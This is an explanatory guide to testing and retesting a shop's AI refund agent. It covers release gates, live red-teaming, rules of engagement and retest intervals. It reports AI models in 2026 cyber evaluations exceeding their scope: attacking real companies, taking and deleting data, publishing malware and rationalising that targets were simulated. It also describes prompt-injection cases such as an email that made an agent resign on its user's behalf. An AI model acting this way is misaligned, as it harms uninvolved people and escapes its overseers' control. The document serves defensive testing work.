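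At first, Srivastava restricts the agent to a sandbox, a closed test environment where no real money moves. After the new check and the retest, he allows a pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days. He blocks a full launch because the ban on unauthorised refunds remains unresolved, though the example doesn't give the number of clean outcomes that would settle it. R-BED's rules also forbid a full launch while any important claim is refuted, so on a literal reading the three planted notes would block it too.

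The restriction is sensible because a 6% bound is loose. If the true rate were 6%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting the agent to 5% of tickets wouldn't prevent this, since a fraudster can keep writing until a message reaches the agent. When a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is refuted or unresolved, R-BED therefore requires a restricted launch to include a tested control outside the model that blocks the harmful route itself.

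### Blocking, restricting or launching

Severity should determine which kind of rule applies. For the shop, the ratings might look like this:

| What the attacker achieves | Severity | Result that blocks the launch | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees another customer's address | Severe and irreversible | One success | Server returns only the logged-in customer's records |
| Gets a refund onto a stranger's card | Serious and easy to repeat | One completed payment | Server accepts only the card used for the order |
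| Gets a refund for a false claim | Moderate | Upper bound above 0.5% | Monthly cap per customer |
| Learns the agent's instructions | Minor | None | None, as the shop assumes that attackers know them |

Average loss alone is a poor basis for these ratings. Srivastava calculates it by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the size of the harm. In one invented comparison, the model fails 4% of the time in both versions, but an external limit cuts the chance of harm after a failure from 80% to 1%. Average loss per session falls from 1.92 units to 0.028, even though the remaining harms are slightly larger. The calculation is useful for comparing safeguards, but it doesn't show how much a shop could lose in a single night. If a forged notice reached 10,000 customers and each one produced a $180 refund, the shop would lose $1.8 million before anyone arrived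 in the morning. A $2,000 daily cap on the agent's refunds would limit the loss to that amount. R-BED therefore calls for at least one such stress scenario for every severe or irreversible harm, and doesn't accept a prohibited harm because the average loss is low.

If a launch test can only be passed or failed, people have to treat thin evidence as one or the other. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) seals its decision rule before the test, uses both an upper and a lower bound, and allows a third outcome for small samples. The shop can do the same with the highest rate it will tolerate. If the upper bound is at or below that limit, the agent passes. If the lower bound is above the limit, the agent fails and goes back to the builders. Otherwise, the testers need more evidence, and the shop can consider a restricted launch in the meantime.

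Many gates in use compare only the measured score with a threshold. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one that promotes, holds or rolls back each new version of an internal marketing assistant. To be promoted, a version must pass at least 95% of its safety tests, which include prompt injections, and must also pass four checks on quality and speed. Across 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions outright, both for failing to cite sources.

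That gate is suitable for detecting when a new version is worse than earlier ones, but its safety threshold would be dangerous for an agent that handles money. One failure in 20 tests scores exactly 95% and passes, although the true failure rate could be over 20%. Even if the true rate were 5%, at least one of 100 independent attacks would almost certainly succeed. A version that let through 30% of attacks would only be held for a person to review, because automatic rejection applies only to scores below 66.5%. Badagi and colleagues likewise regard a single passing run as weak evidence, and recommend setting known limits beyond which an organisation shouldn't deploy a system.

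R-BED has five outcomes: deploy, restrict, escalate to someone with more authority, remediate and retest, or stop. Restricting is the easiest to abuse, because a team under pressure can call almost any launch a pilot. The conditions for a restricted launch should therefore name the permitted customers and actions, the greatest possible loss, the end date, and the external limit that blocks each serious attack. For the refund agent, that might mean 200 volunteers, refunds only to the original card, $500 a day in total, and a colleague's approval for each payment. If the server still lets the agent open any customer's record, the pilot should wait, because an attack through one volunteer's inbox could expose the address of a customer who never agreed to take part.

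## How can a live application be tested safely?

The shop has launched its refund agent as a pilot. Before the launch, testers attacked a copy with the same model, instructions and filters. Since then, during an outage, an engineer gave the live agent permission to open every customer's record and forgot to withdraw it. The testers also used short, tidy records for invented customers, while some real records hold ten years of staff notes, including text pasted from emails. The live refund tool also feeds a warehouse program that ships a replacement for every damage refund. The earlier tests could not reveal problems with the new permission, the real records or the warehouse program, or show whether anyone at the shop would notice a theft. Only a test in production can do that, and DORA already requires such tests of selected financial firms.

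Monitoring also covers the live application, but on its own it is tested only when a real attack happens. If the alarm for repeated refunds doesn't go off for a month, there may have been no attacks, or someone may have disconnected it. A tester can check by sending four refunds to one test card at a known time and seeing whether the alarm goes off soon afterwards. Srivastava distinguishes continuous monitoring from scheduled challenge, in which someone deliberately causes failures to see whether the controls respond. He includes the monitor among the controls to challenge, and would also run some challenges during partial outages and under heavy load.

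### Attacking an identical copy

The safest method is to rebuild the copy from the live application's current settings and rerun the regression suite on the copy. If the copy includes the live permissions, this would catch the engineer's mistake without affecting any customers.

A copy of the live application can still do harm if someone connects it to the real payment company or fills it with real customer records. Before the first attack, testers should request a one-cent refund through the copy and confirm that no payment request left the test environment.

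OpenAI has automated a version of this method for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which the agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before submitting a final attack. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

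In one attack it found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. After finding a new class of such attacks, OpenAI trained the agent against them and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the record of each successful attack to improve the safeguards around the model, and can imitate techniques it sees real attackers using.

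OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. But OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how much the update helped. The attacker also practises in a simulator, so this work provides little evidence about settings that exist only on users' own computers.

### Planted accounts and marked data

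The next step is to add invented customers to the live service. Staff can open 20 accounts, place small orders and pay with cards that the shop controls. Each account has a unique address, as in the test of the bought helpdesk software, so testers can trace a leak to the record it came from.

A shop can use invented customers to test its live agent's real permissions. A tester writes in as one of them and asks for another's address. If the agent provides it, the shop has found a serious flaw without disclosing a real customer's address.

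An attack aimed at invented records may reach a real one. Testers should agree to stop at the first real record and report it without looking any further. Invented orders can also cause smaller problems. A warehouse worker might pack an order for a customer who doesn't exist, or an accountant might include it in the year's sales.

Planted records are less useful for detecting real thefts. If 20 of the shop's 200,000 records are planted, a thief who takes 100 at random has about a 1% chance of taking a planted one, and a thief who takes 10,000 has about a 64% chance.

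### Automated attacks on the live service

A program can send stored attacks to the live inbox on a schedule, using only the planted accounts. It can detect unannounced changes, such as a disabled filter or a new model version from the developer. The same program would detect these changes on a copy of the application only if someone had also made them there.

Live testing can also harm customers outside the test. Five hundred hostile messages may delay genuine complaints or use up the day's refund limit. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, an instruction planted during a test could affect another customer's refund days later. Staff who receive the same false alarm every morning may stop reading alarms.

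The program should therefore send a fixed list of attacks whose effects testers have already seen on the copy. An AI attacker that invents its own methods finds more, but nobody knows beforehand what it will try. It might attack the payment company's website because that looks easier than attacking the shop's agent. The shop should run such an attacker only against the copy until it can reliably contain it.

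### Exercises that test the staff

In an announced exercise, staff know the date and roughly what will happen. The shop can test its procedure by finding out who can switch the agent off, whether that person's login still works, and how long it takes to move customers to human colleagues. Because staff are expecting the attack, the shop can't learn whether anybody would have noticed it without warning.

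An unannounced exercise can test how staff respond to fraud, because only a few people know about it and the rest see what they would see in a real one. Srivastava recommends giving human reviewers some cases with deliberate errors during their normal workload, then measuring how many they catch, how many good cases they wrongly stop and how quickly they escalate. He gives no credit for a reviewer who can't block or reverse the action. At the shop, a colleague who receives a report of each refund the next morning might spot every theft, but too late to prevent it.

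Such an exercise can also test safeguards together. Suppose the filter misses 10% of forged notices and reviewers miss 20%. If these misses were independent, 2% of forged notices would get past both. But a notice may get past both because it resembles routine paperwork, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Srivastava uses the whole range unless there is evidence of independence. The shop can narrow the range by sending the same notices through both safeguards.

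Staff believe the attack is real, so they may freeze genuine customers' accounts, shut down the service on its busiest day or call the police. They may also mistake a real attack for part of the exercise. At least one person on duty should have the list of test messages and be able to tell colleagues within minutes whether an alarm is real. The shop should also promise not to punish anyone for missing a planted error, or staff will start hiding their mistakes.

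### Rewards for outside researchers

Some companies pay outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. These outsiders bring ideas that the company's own testers never had, but the company can't choose who takes part or supervise them.

Outsiders began finding flaws in Atlas soon after its launch. Fortune (2025) reports that one user showed how a button on a web page could secretly replace the contents of the clipboard with a malicious link when the agent clicked it. The victim might later paste the link without noticing.

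A live test could have caught this flaw only by covering the web page, the agent's click, the clipboard on the user's computer and the user's next paste. A tester who checked only the agent's actions would have seen an ordinary click. The shop has a similar weakness if its agent copies a customer's claim into an account note and a colleague relies on the note the next day. Testers need to follow the planted text everywhere a person or program might use it.

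If the shop offers a reward for proof that someone can steal a refund, a researcher may steal one or test the idea on a neighbour's account. The shop should therefore supply test accounts, forbid attacks on real customers, and promise not to sue people who follow the rules. It should also agree with researchers on how long it has to fix a flaw before they can publish it. If the shop opened the programme before it had staff to handle the reports, strangers would know how to attack the agent and nobody would be fixing it.

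### When tests reached real organisations

In several tests that developers ran in 2026 to measure how well their models could attack computers, the models went beyond the intended limits and acted against systems that nobody had agreed to test. These weren't tests of live applications, but they matter to anyone who uses an AI attacker.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched records of its own evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations during simulated exercises. The models had internet access, although the instructions said they did not, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the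 testing company Irregular. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. A company spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. The article adds that OpenAI had reported a breach through a misconfigured environment that same week, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

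The UK AI Security Institute's case was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. The e-discovery group EDRM (2026) warns against confusing this kind of out-of-scope behaviour with an escape from a sealed environment.

| Model under test | Internet access | What it did outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
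| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Open by mistake | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real |
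| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Open by mistake | Exploited a weakness in an outside service |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at the UK AI Security Institute | On deliberately | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, including Mythos 5's failed attempts to influence real software maintainers under invented identities |

The companies disagree about how much the models were to blame. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise says that the main case it examined revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the target was poorly protected. But in a later, more detailed assessment, Anthropic withdrew its confident claims about what the models had believed. It found that they had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

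The later assessment is more convincing because Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with changed evidence. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Clear instructions would therefore have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have failed with Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of such a test, but still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

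Isolation still comes first, since Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But the British case shows why isolation can't be the only protection. Testing a live application requires some connection to real systems, and so does some research on attackers.

The incidents were also easy to miss. In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a harmful one. Irregular says that the incidents usually occurred late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which staff found only while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

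### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are written limits on what testers may attack and how. The failures above suggest that the shop's rules should start by requiring isolation, and that someone should check it before every run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model. Before each evaluation, testers confirm this and ask the model to look for a way out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. The shop can't seal off a live service this way, but it can restrict the attacking program to the shop's inbox and the planted accounts. Before each run, a tester should try to open an outside website from the attacker's machine and confirm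 that the connection fails.

One check at the start isn't enough. Irregular invented a company name for its exercise, and its background check missed a little-known real domain with that name. New domains are also registered all the time, so a safe name can become unsafe. The shop should give its invented customers email addresses at a domain it owns.

The rules should tell an AI attacker which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You have no internet access" can be false. It also advises checking that the task is possible, since an agent that can't reach its target will often look for another way. The shop should therefore postpone a test if the planted account is locked that morning.

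Testers need written permission from everyone whose systems the test might touch. For the refund agent, that means at least the model's developer, the payment company and the host of the shop's servers. Each can consent only for its own systems, so the payment company can't authorise an attack on the customer's bank. The permission should state the dates, the accounts involved, the permitted actions and a phone number that someone will answer during the test.

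The shop should also talk to a lawyer before testing starts. In TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*, a panel of lawyers and security specialists warns that the other side in a lawsuit may obtain the test records. Copying a lawyer into emails isn't enough to keep them confidential. A known flaw that the shop chose not to fix would look especially bad in court. Even so, the panel says that documented testing and repairs help a company show that it took reasonable care.

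Limits on money and actions should be outside the attacker's control. Mythos 5 looked for ways to pay for a phone number during its exercise, including payment credentials and cryptocurrency, so an instruction not to spend money would be a weak safeguard. The shop could have the payment company reject any test refund that goes to an unlisted card or brings the refund total above $50. It could also cap the run at 200 messages and block deletions.

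Both the people running the test and the attacking program need a way to stop it. One button should cancel the attacker's access, pause the agent's refund tool and send customers to human staff, and someone should try the button before the test begins. An AI attacker should also be able to end its own run and report why. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to abort, and it went on to break into outside systems.

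Somebody with the authority to stop the test should supervise the whole run. Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an AI attacker that starts in the afternoon needs overnight supervision or an automatic stop at the end of the shift. Software can help by checking each action before it takes effect, and Anthropic now uses a monitor that blocks suspected escapes, ends the task and alerts a person.

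The monitor needs to be given the rules of the particular test. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag most of what happens in an attack exercise, including everything the testers intended. For the shop, a payment to an unlisted card or a connection to an unlisted address would be a better trigger for an alarm than suspicious wording. The monitor also shouldn't accept the attacker's explanation of its behaviour. Anthropic found that monitors reading its models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation.

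The shop should begin the clean-up by cancelling the attacker's passwords and keys, even if the test went well. Testers then reverse the refunds, remove planted notes and orders, and restore any help articles they changed. They should also clear the agent's memory of the test and keep the conversations out of any training data. If every planted message contains the same rare string of letters, testers can search for that string to find what they missed. The shop must keep the attack log after the clean-up, so it should store the log somewhere the attacker can't write to.

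Some effects will remain after cleanup. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, but deleting it didn't remove it from the 15 systems that had already run it. If a test message leaves the shop's control, someone has to contact whoever received it, explain what it does and help them remove it.

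## When should an application be tested again?

Suppose the shop's testers finish on 1 March without finding a way to steal a refund. By June, the shop has rewritten the refund instructions twice and given the agent a tool for issuing gift cards. The model's developer has changed the model without announcing it, and a researcher has published a new kind of forged notice. The March tests didn't cover any of these changes or the new attack.

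Each cause needs its own remedy. The shop knows about its own changes, so it can list which ones require a new test and run it before they go live. It may never hear about the developer's changes, so it should keep the same model version where it can and check routinely for differences. Nobody will tell the shop what fraudsters have learned, so it also needs scheduled tests, even in months when the application stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacking model can beat a target that a weaker one could not.

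### Changes that call for a new test

A retest trigger is an event that requires testing before the next scheduled date. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

| Trigger | Example at the shop | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer retires the version the shop uses | All stored attacks, then new ones from skilled testers |
| Instructions | The refund period grows from 30 to 60 days | All stored attacks and a set of honest requests |
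| Tools | The agent can now issue gift cards | Attacks from every way in that aim at the new tool |
| Permissions | An engineer opens all customer records during an outage | Requests for other customers' data |
| Data sources | The agent starts reading product reviews | Instructions planted in reviews, aimed at every action |
| Safeguards | The review limit rises from $200 to $500 | Forced refunds just below and above the new limit |
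| Incidents | A customer asks about a refund she never received | The attack that worked, and variations on it |
| New attacks | A researcher publishes a trick that works on similar agents | The trick, adapted to the shop's emails and tools |

The earlier map of the agent had six ways in and five actions. A new tool adds six pairs to it, one for each way in, and a new data source adds five, one for each action. The testers can start with those pairs, but they should also look for attacks that combine the new tool with an old one.

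The shop can model its list on the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?*, which lists kinds of change that an organisation must assess, including new software, a different flow of card data and a change of supplier. It also includes changes to logging and monitoring, which are easy to forget because they don't alter what the application does. Somebody has to decide whether each listed change is significant enough to require a test, and the shop should make that person write down the reason.

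Even organisations with detailed rules for software can lack clear guidance for AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI project through the US Defense Department's process for buying software and found weak or missing directions on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance declines.

Two changes are harder to test together than one after the other. If the shop adopts a new model and rewrites the refund instructions at the same time, and a forged notice then works, the team can't tell which change let it through. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing the new model with the old instructions first, and changing the instructions only when those results are stable. After a model change, they would first check the failures the team had fixed by rewording the instructions, because the new model may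 respond differently to the same words.

The shop can test a planned change before customers see it, but an incident or a published attack concerns an agent that is already live. Testers should try a published attack on the copy within a day or so, and the shop can lower the agent's refund cap until they have. If an incident does serious or irreversible harm, Srivastava would stop the application until someone has reviewed it. Badagi and colleagues would also add the incident to the stored tests and, before the fix goes live, confirm that the tests detect it. Otherwise, a clean result after the fix might only mean that the tests can't detect the problem.

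### When the supplier changes the model

Developers often let customers pin a model, which means the customer's software keeps using one exact version instead of the newest one. The shop should pin its model, because otherwise an upgrade can reach its application without passing through its release gate.

Pinning only postpones the retest. Badagi and colleagues report that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so the shop should put the retirement date in its calendar and leave time to test the successor. An old version may also lack the training against recent attacks that its developer gives newer versions. If the shop stays on a pinned model for a year, its test results will stay stable even as attackers get better at fooling that model.

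A model can change even when its version is pinned. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) notes that a provider may alter the software or hardware that runs the model, adjust the model after a new jailbreak, or switch to a compressed version to save money. The paper also cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with altered instructions. Grok's maker blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

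Chauvin and colleagues developed a very cheap way to detect such changes. A program sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for a one-token reply (a token is a word or part of a word). Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the program collects several replies from each of two periods and compares the average log probability of each token. It then shuffles the replies between the two periods many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

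At GPT-4.1's prices, running this check every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives in the study. In most of the tests, which used five small open-weight models, the check also detected smaller changes than the alternatives did. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had trouble with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model.

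Chauvin and colleagues then ran the check hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a model, and found 37 likely changes. The rate varied a lot between providers, averaging 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. A company that tests only at launch could easily miss such a change.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, return the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also looks for cheap checks that customers can run without special access to the model. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an hourly check will produce about 88 false alarms a year, so the shop should set a stricter threshold or require two alarms in a row. It should also spread the checks over the day, because a provider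 that switches to a lighter model at busy times would pass a check that always runs at 3 a.m.

An alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the agent became easier to steal from. Even a new graphics chip in the provider's data centre might set it off. The sensible response is to rerun the stored attacks at once and call in the testers if any succeed.

The shop should also run stored attacks when there is no alarm. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the full set of tests at least daily and investigating if scores fall by more than 5% in a week. For the refund agent, a larger nightly set can detect smaller changes. If a silent change raises the success rate of forged notices from zero to 5%, testing 60 different notices has about a 95% chance of producing at least one success on the first night. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, the chance is 26% on the first night and 88% within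 a week, provided the shop uses different notices each night.

The shop could also ask its supplier for notice of changes. Under the EU's DORA, a financial firm's contracts for critical functions must require suppliers to report developments that might materially affect their service. The shop's contract could specifically require notice of changes to the model, its filters and its default instructions, so that the supplier can't decide alone which changes are material.

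### How much evidence a change voids

If every change voided every test result, the shop would have to repeat a month of work whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. The staff would soon stop reporting changes. Srivastava's R-BED, which has not been validated, is meant to avoid needless retesting by linking each piece of evidence to the components it depends on.

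For each test result, the team records the exact configuration it tested and rates how much the result depends on each component. The rating can be critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the team classes the change as a patch, minor or major, and looks up the consequence:

| The evidence's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
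| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person checks whether the evidence still holds. If a retest is required, the team must rerun the test before using the evidence for new decisions, though the application may keep operating until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, it no longer supports the claim, so the claim becomes unresolved and someone with authority must reconsider whether the application may run.

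Srivastava applies the table to his invented refund agent, which has four pieces of evidence: the test that forced the agent to request refunds above its limit, a check that customers can't see each other's data, a drill for the monitoring, and a drill for how fast the monitoring detects a problem.

| Change | Refund-limit test | Account-data test | Monitoring drill | Detection-speed drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
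| Patch to the instructions | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the control on account queries | No effect | Retest | No effect | No effect |
| Minor model update | Retest | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Major model change | Invalid | Retest | Review | No effect |

After a major model change, the team therefore has to replace one result, rerun one test and review one drill, but can leave the fourth item unchanged. After a minor change to the account control, it only has to rerun that control's test.

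These answers depend on the dependency ratings, which Srivastava chose as illustrations, and one rating is debatable. He rates the refund-limit test as critically dependent on the model, but the limit is a check on the server, outside the model. If the shop tested that check by replacing the model with a script, as it did before launch, a new model shouldn't make the server accept a $5,000 refund. The shop could reasonably rate the model as peripheral to this result, and a major model change would then need only a review. A new model should still void all the evidence on forged notices, because there the testers measured the model's response.

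R-BED is also too lax about small wording changes, because its table lets a team patch the instructions without retesting anything, even when the evidence depends critically on those instructions. Badagi and colleagues would test every change to the instructions, because a few words can alter a model's behaviour across many inputs. Their rule is better for automated tests, which cost little to repeat, while R-BED's table is more useful for deciding when to bring back the human testers, whose time is expensive.

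A team in a hurry may be tempted to call a major change minor. The shop can make this harder by defining each size of change in terms a reviewer can check. For example, any new tool, new permission or new model version could count as major, while a patch could mean a change of fewer than ten words that mentions no amount, deadline or card. To guard against careless records, R-BED by default requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if a piece of evidence lists no dependencies.

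### Adding up small changes

Suppose the agent's instructions allow refunds for "faulty goods". In April, someone changes this to "faulty or unsatisfactory goods" because a customer complained about a scratched box. In May, a colleague shortens it to "unsatisfactory goods", and in June another adds that goods are unsatisfactory if the customer is unhappy with them. Each edit is small, but after all three the agent will refund almost anybody.

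Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED doesn't model accumulated patches and tells organisations to set their own limit. A rough calculation can help them choose one. If each patch has a 2% chance of opening a weakness, the chance of at least one weakness is about 10% after five patches and about 33% after twenty. An organisation that wants to keep the chance below 10% could therefore allow four patches before a full retest. The 2% is invented, but after a year the organisation could replace it with the share of its own patches that caused a stored attack to succeed.

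Counting changes doesn't distinguish twenty corrected commas from twenty changes to the refund rules. So the shop should also compare the current instructions with the version that the testers last attacked, and classify the whole difference as if it were a single change. In June, the reviewer would see that "faulty goods" had become "goods the customer is unhappy with" and classify the difference as major.

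The same comparison should cover permissions and settings. Over six months, an agent might gain access to order notes, then delivery photographs, then the names of household members, each for a good reason.

### The intervals that others use

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months, with extra tests after a model upgrade or a new tool connection. It describes these intervals as a reasonable starting point and suggests more frequent tests for agents that change more often.

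Srivastava divides applications into four monitoring tiers, with their controls retested monthly, quarterly, half-yearly or yearly. An application goes into the strictest tier if it could do serious harm and either its controls are unproven, its evidence is out of date, or its monitoring might react too late. The shop rates a leaked address as severe and irreversible, so its agent would start with monthly retests. Once the shop had verified the controls and shown that it could detect an attack quickly, the agent could move to quarterly retests, but never to less frequent ones.

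PCI DSS requires penetration tests every year, but service providers must test the barriers between their card systems and other networks every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

FMA's *DORA*, a summary by Austria's financial regulator, lists tests after larger changes, incidents and upgrades, in addition to DORA's yearly and three-yearly tests. The regulation's articles on testing specifically require central securities depositories, which hold securities, and central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of trades, to look for vulnerabilities each time they deploy or redeploy an application that supports a critical function.

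| Source | What to repeat | Longest interval | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badagi and colleagues | Stored tests of every instruction | One day | Professional judgement |
| Srivastava | Tests of safeguards | One month to one year, by tier | "Illustrative defaults" |
| Microsoft | Automated red-team scans | Three months, or six for lower-risk agents | A suggested starting point, with no data |
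| PCI DSS | Penetration tests | 12 months | A fixed minimum, with no data in the requirement |
| DORA | Tests of critical systems | One year | A fixed minimum, with no data in the article |
| DORA | Threat-led penetration tests | Three years, unless the authority changes it | A fixed minimum, with no data in the article |

None of these sources gives evidence that its interval prevents more harm than a longer or shorter one. Srivastava acknowledges this and tells organisations to set and justify their own intervals. The intervals also apply to different kinds of test. A stored set of attacks can run overnight, while the active part of a threat-led test lasts at least twelve weeks, so no bank could repeat it monthly. The longer intervals probably reflect the resources a test requires more than any estimate of how quickly new weaknesses appear.

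Under PCI DSS, testing at the minimum frequency may not be enough. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces the standard's objective for penetration testing, which is to verify defences "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks". WithPCI's *Description of Timeframes Used in PCI DSS Requirements* explains that when the standard requires something "periodically", the organisation chooses the frequency and must support it with its own risk analysis. The shop can choose how often to test its agent in the same way, but it needs a method for the risk analysis.

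### Calculating an interval

Testing more often costs more, while testing less often gives attackers more time to use each new weakness. The best interval balances the two costs, and the shop can calculate it from three numbers:

- c, the cost of one test
- λ (lambda), the number of new weaknesses that appear in a year
- h, the expected loss if one weakness stays open for a year

Let T be the time between tests, in years. The shop runs 1/T tests a year, so testing costs c/T. If weaknesses appear at random times and each test finds all of them, an average weakness stays open for half an interval, or T/2. Each one then costs hT/2, and λ of them cost λhT/2. The total yearly cost is

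c/T + λhT/2.

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on testing as it would add in losses, which happens when c/T² = λh/2. Solving for T gives

T = √(2c/λh).

Suppose a human test costs $20,000, four new weaknesses appear each year, and each open weakness would cost $1 million a year. All three inputs are invented. The best interval between tests is √(40,000/4,000,000) = 0.1 years, or 36.5 days. The table compares it with some rounder ones.

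| Time between tests | Testing per year | Expected losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $1,040,000 | $38,000 | $1,078,000 |
| 36.5 days | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Three months | $80,000 | $500,000 | $580,000 |
| One year | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,020,000 |

If an automated test costing $200 could find the same weaknesses, the best interval would be 3.65 days. A test that costs a hundredth as much should run only ten times as often, because the best interval is proportional to the square root of the test's cost.

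The calculation also assumes that the shop fixes each weakness immediately. If repairs take two weeks, four weaknesses a year add about $153,000 in expected losses, however often the shop tests. A shop that takes two months to repair weaknesses should speed up repairs before it pays for more tests.

Real tests miss things. Suppose each test finds an open weakness with probability d. The first test still comes half an interval after the weakness appears, on average, but the shop needs an average of 1/d tests to find it, and each test after the first adds another full interval. The average time open is therefore T/2 + T(1/d − 1), or T(1/d − 1/2). Putting this in place of T/2 gives

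T = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2))).

When d is 0.5, the best interval falls from 36.5 days to 21, and the total yearly cost rises from $400,000 to about $693,000. Testers who found every weakness for the same fee would save the shop about $293,000 a year, so the shop might pay a better team more and test less often.

This version of the formula only works if each test has a new chance of finding what the last one missed. If a program sends the same 300 messages every time, every run will miss a weakness that none of those messages can reach. The model's randomness gives a repeated message a small chance of a different result, but a program that sends only forged delivery notices still won't test how the application handles a forged invoice.

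If the stored messages always find half of the new weaknesses and never find the rest, the best interval between runs is about 52 days, because more frequent runs help with only that half. Under the formula for independent tests, the shop would have repeated its useless messages every 21 days. The other half of the weaknesses stay open until something else reveals them, perhaps a theft. If that takes a year for each weakness, they cost $2 million a year, and changing how often the stored messages run cannot reduce that cost. Microsoft therefore asks for new attack scenarios in each recurring scan and warns against rerunning the same set indefinitely.

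### When the inputs are guesses

The shop can get a quote for c from a testing company, but it will have to guess λ and h. It can't use Chauvin and colleagues' count of model changes as λ, because most changes may not create a weakness and many weaknesses appear without a model change.

The total cost is not very sensitive to errors in the guess. If the true value of λh is four times the shop's guess, its interval is twice as long as it should be and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. The cost is also 25% above the minimum if the true value is a quarter of the guess, which makes the interval half as long as it should be. An interval four times as long as it should be, or a quarter as long, roughly doubles the cost.

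A shop that can't settle on one guess can use a range. Suppose it thinks that between one and ten new weaknesses appear each year, and that each would cost between $100,000 and $2 million if it stayed open. The best interval for a $20,000 test is then anywhere from 16 to 231 days. The shop can choose from that range by looking for the interval that would cost it least if it turned out to be wrong. Testing monthly would cost at most about $181,000 a year more than the best choice, whichever end of the range is true. Testing quarterly could cost nearly $1.7 million a year more if the highest guesses are right. The shop should therefore choose an interval near the shorter end, because a neglected weakness could cost far more than an unnecessary $20,000 test.

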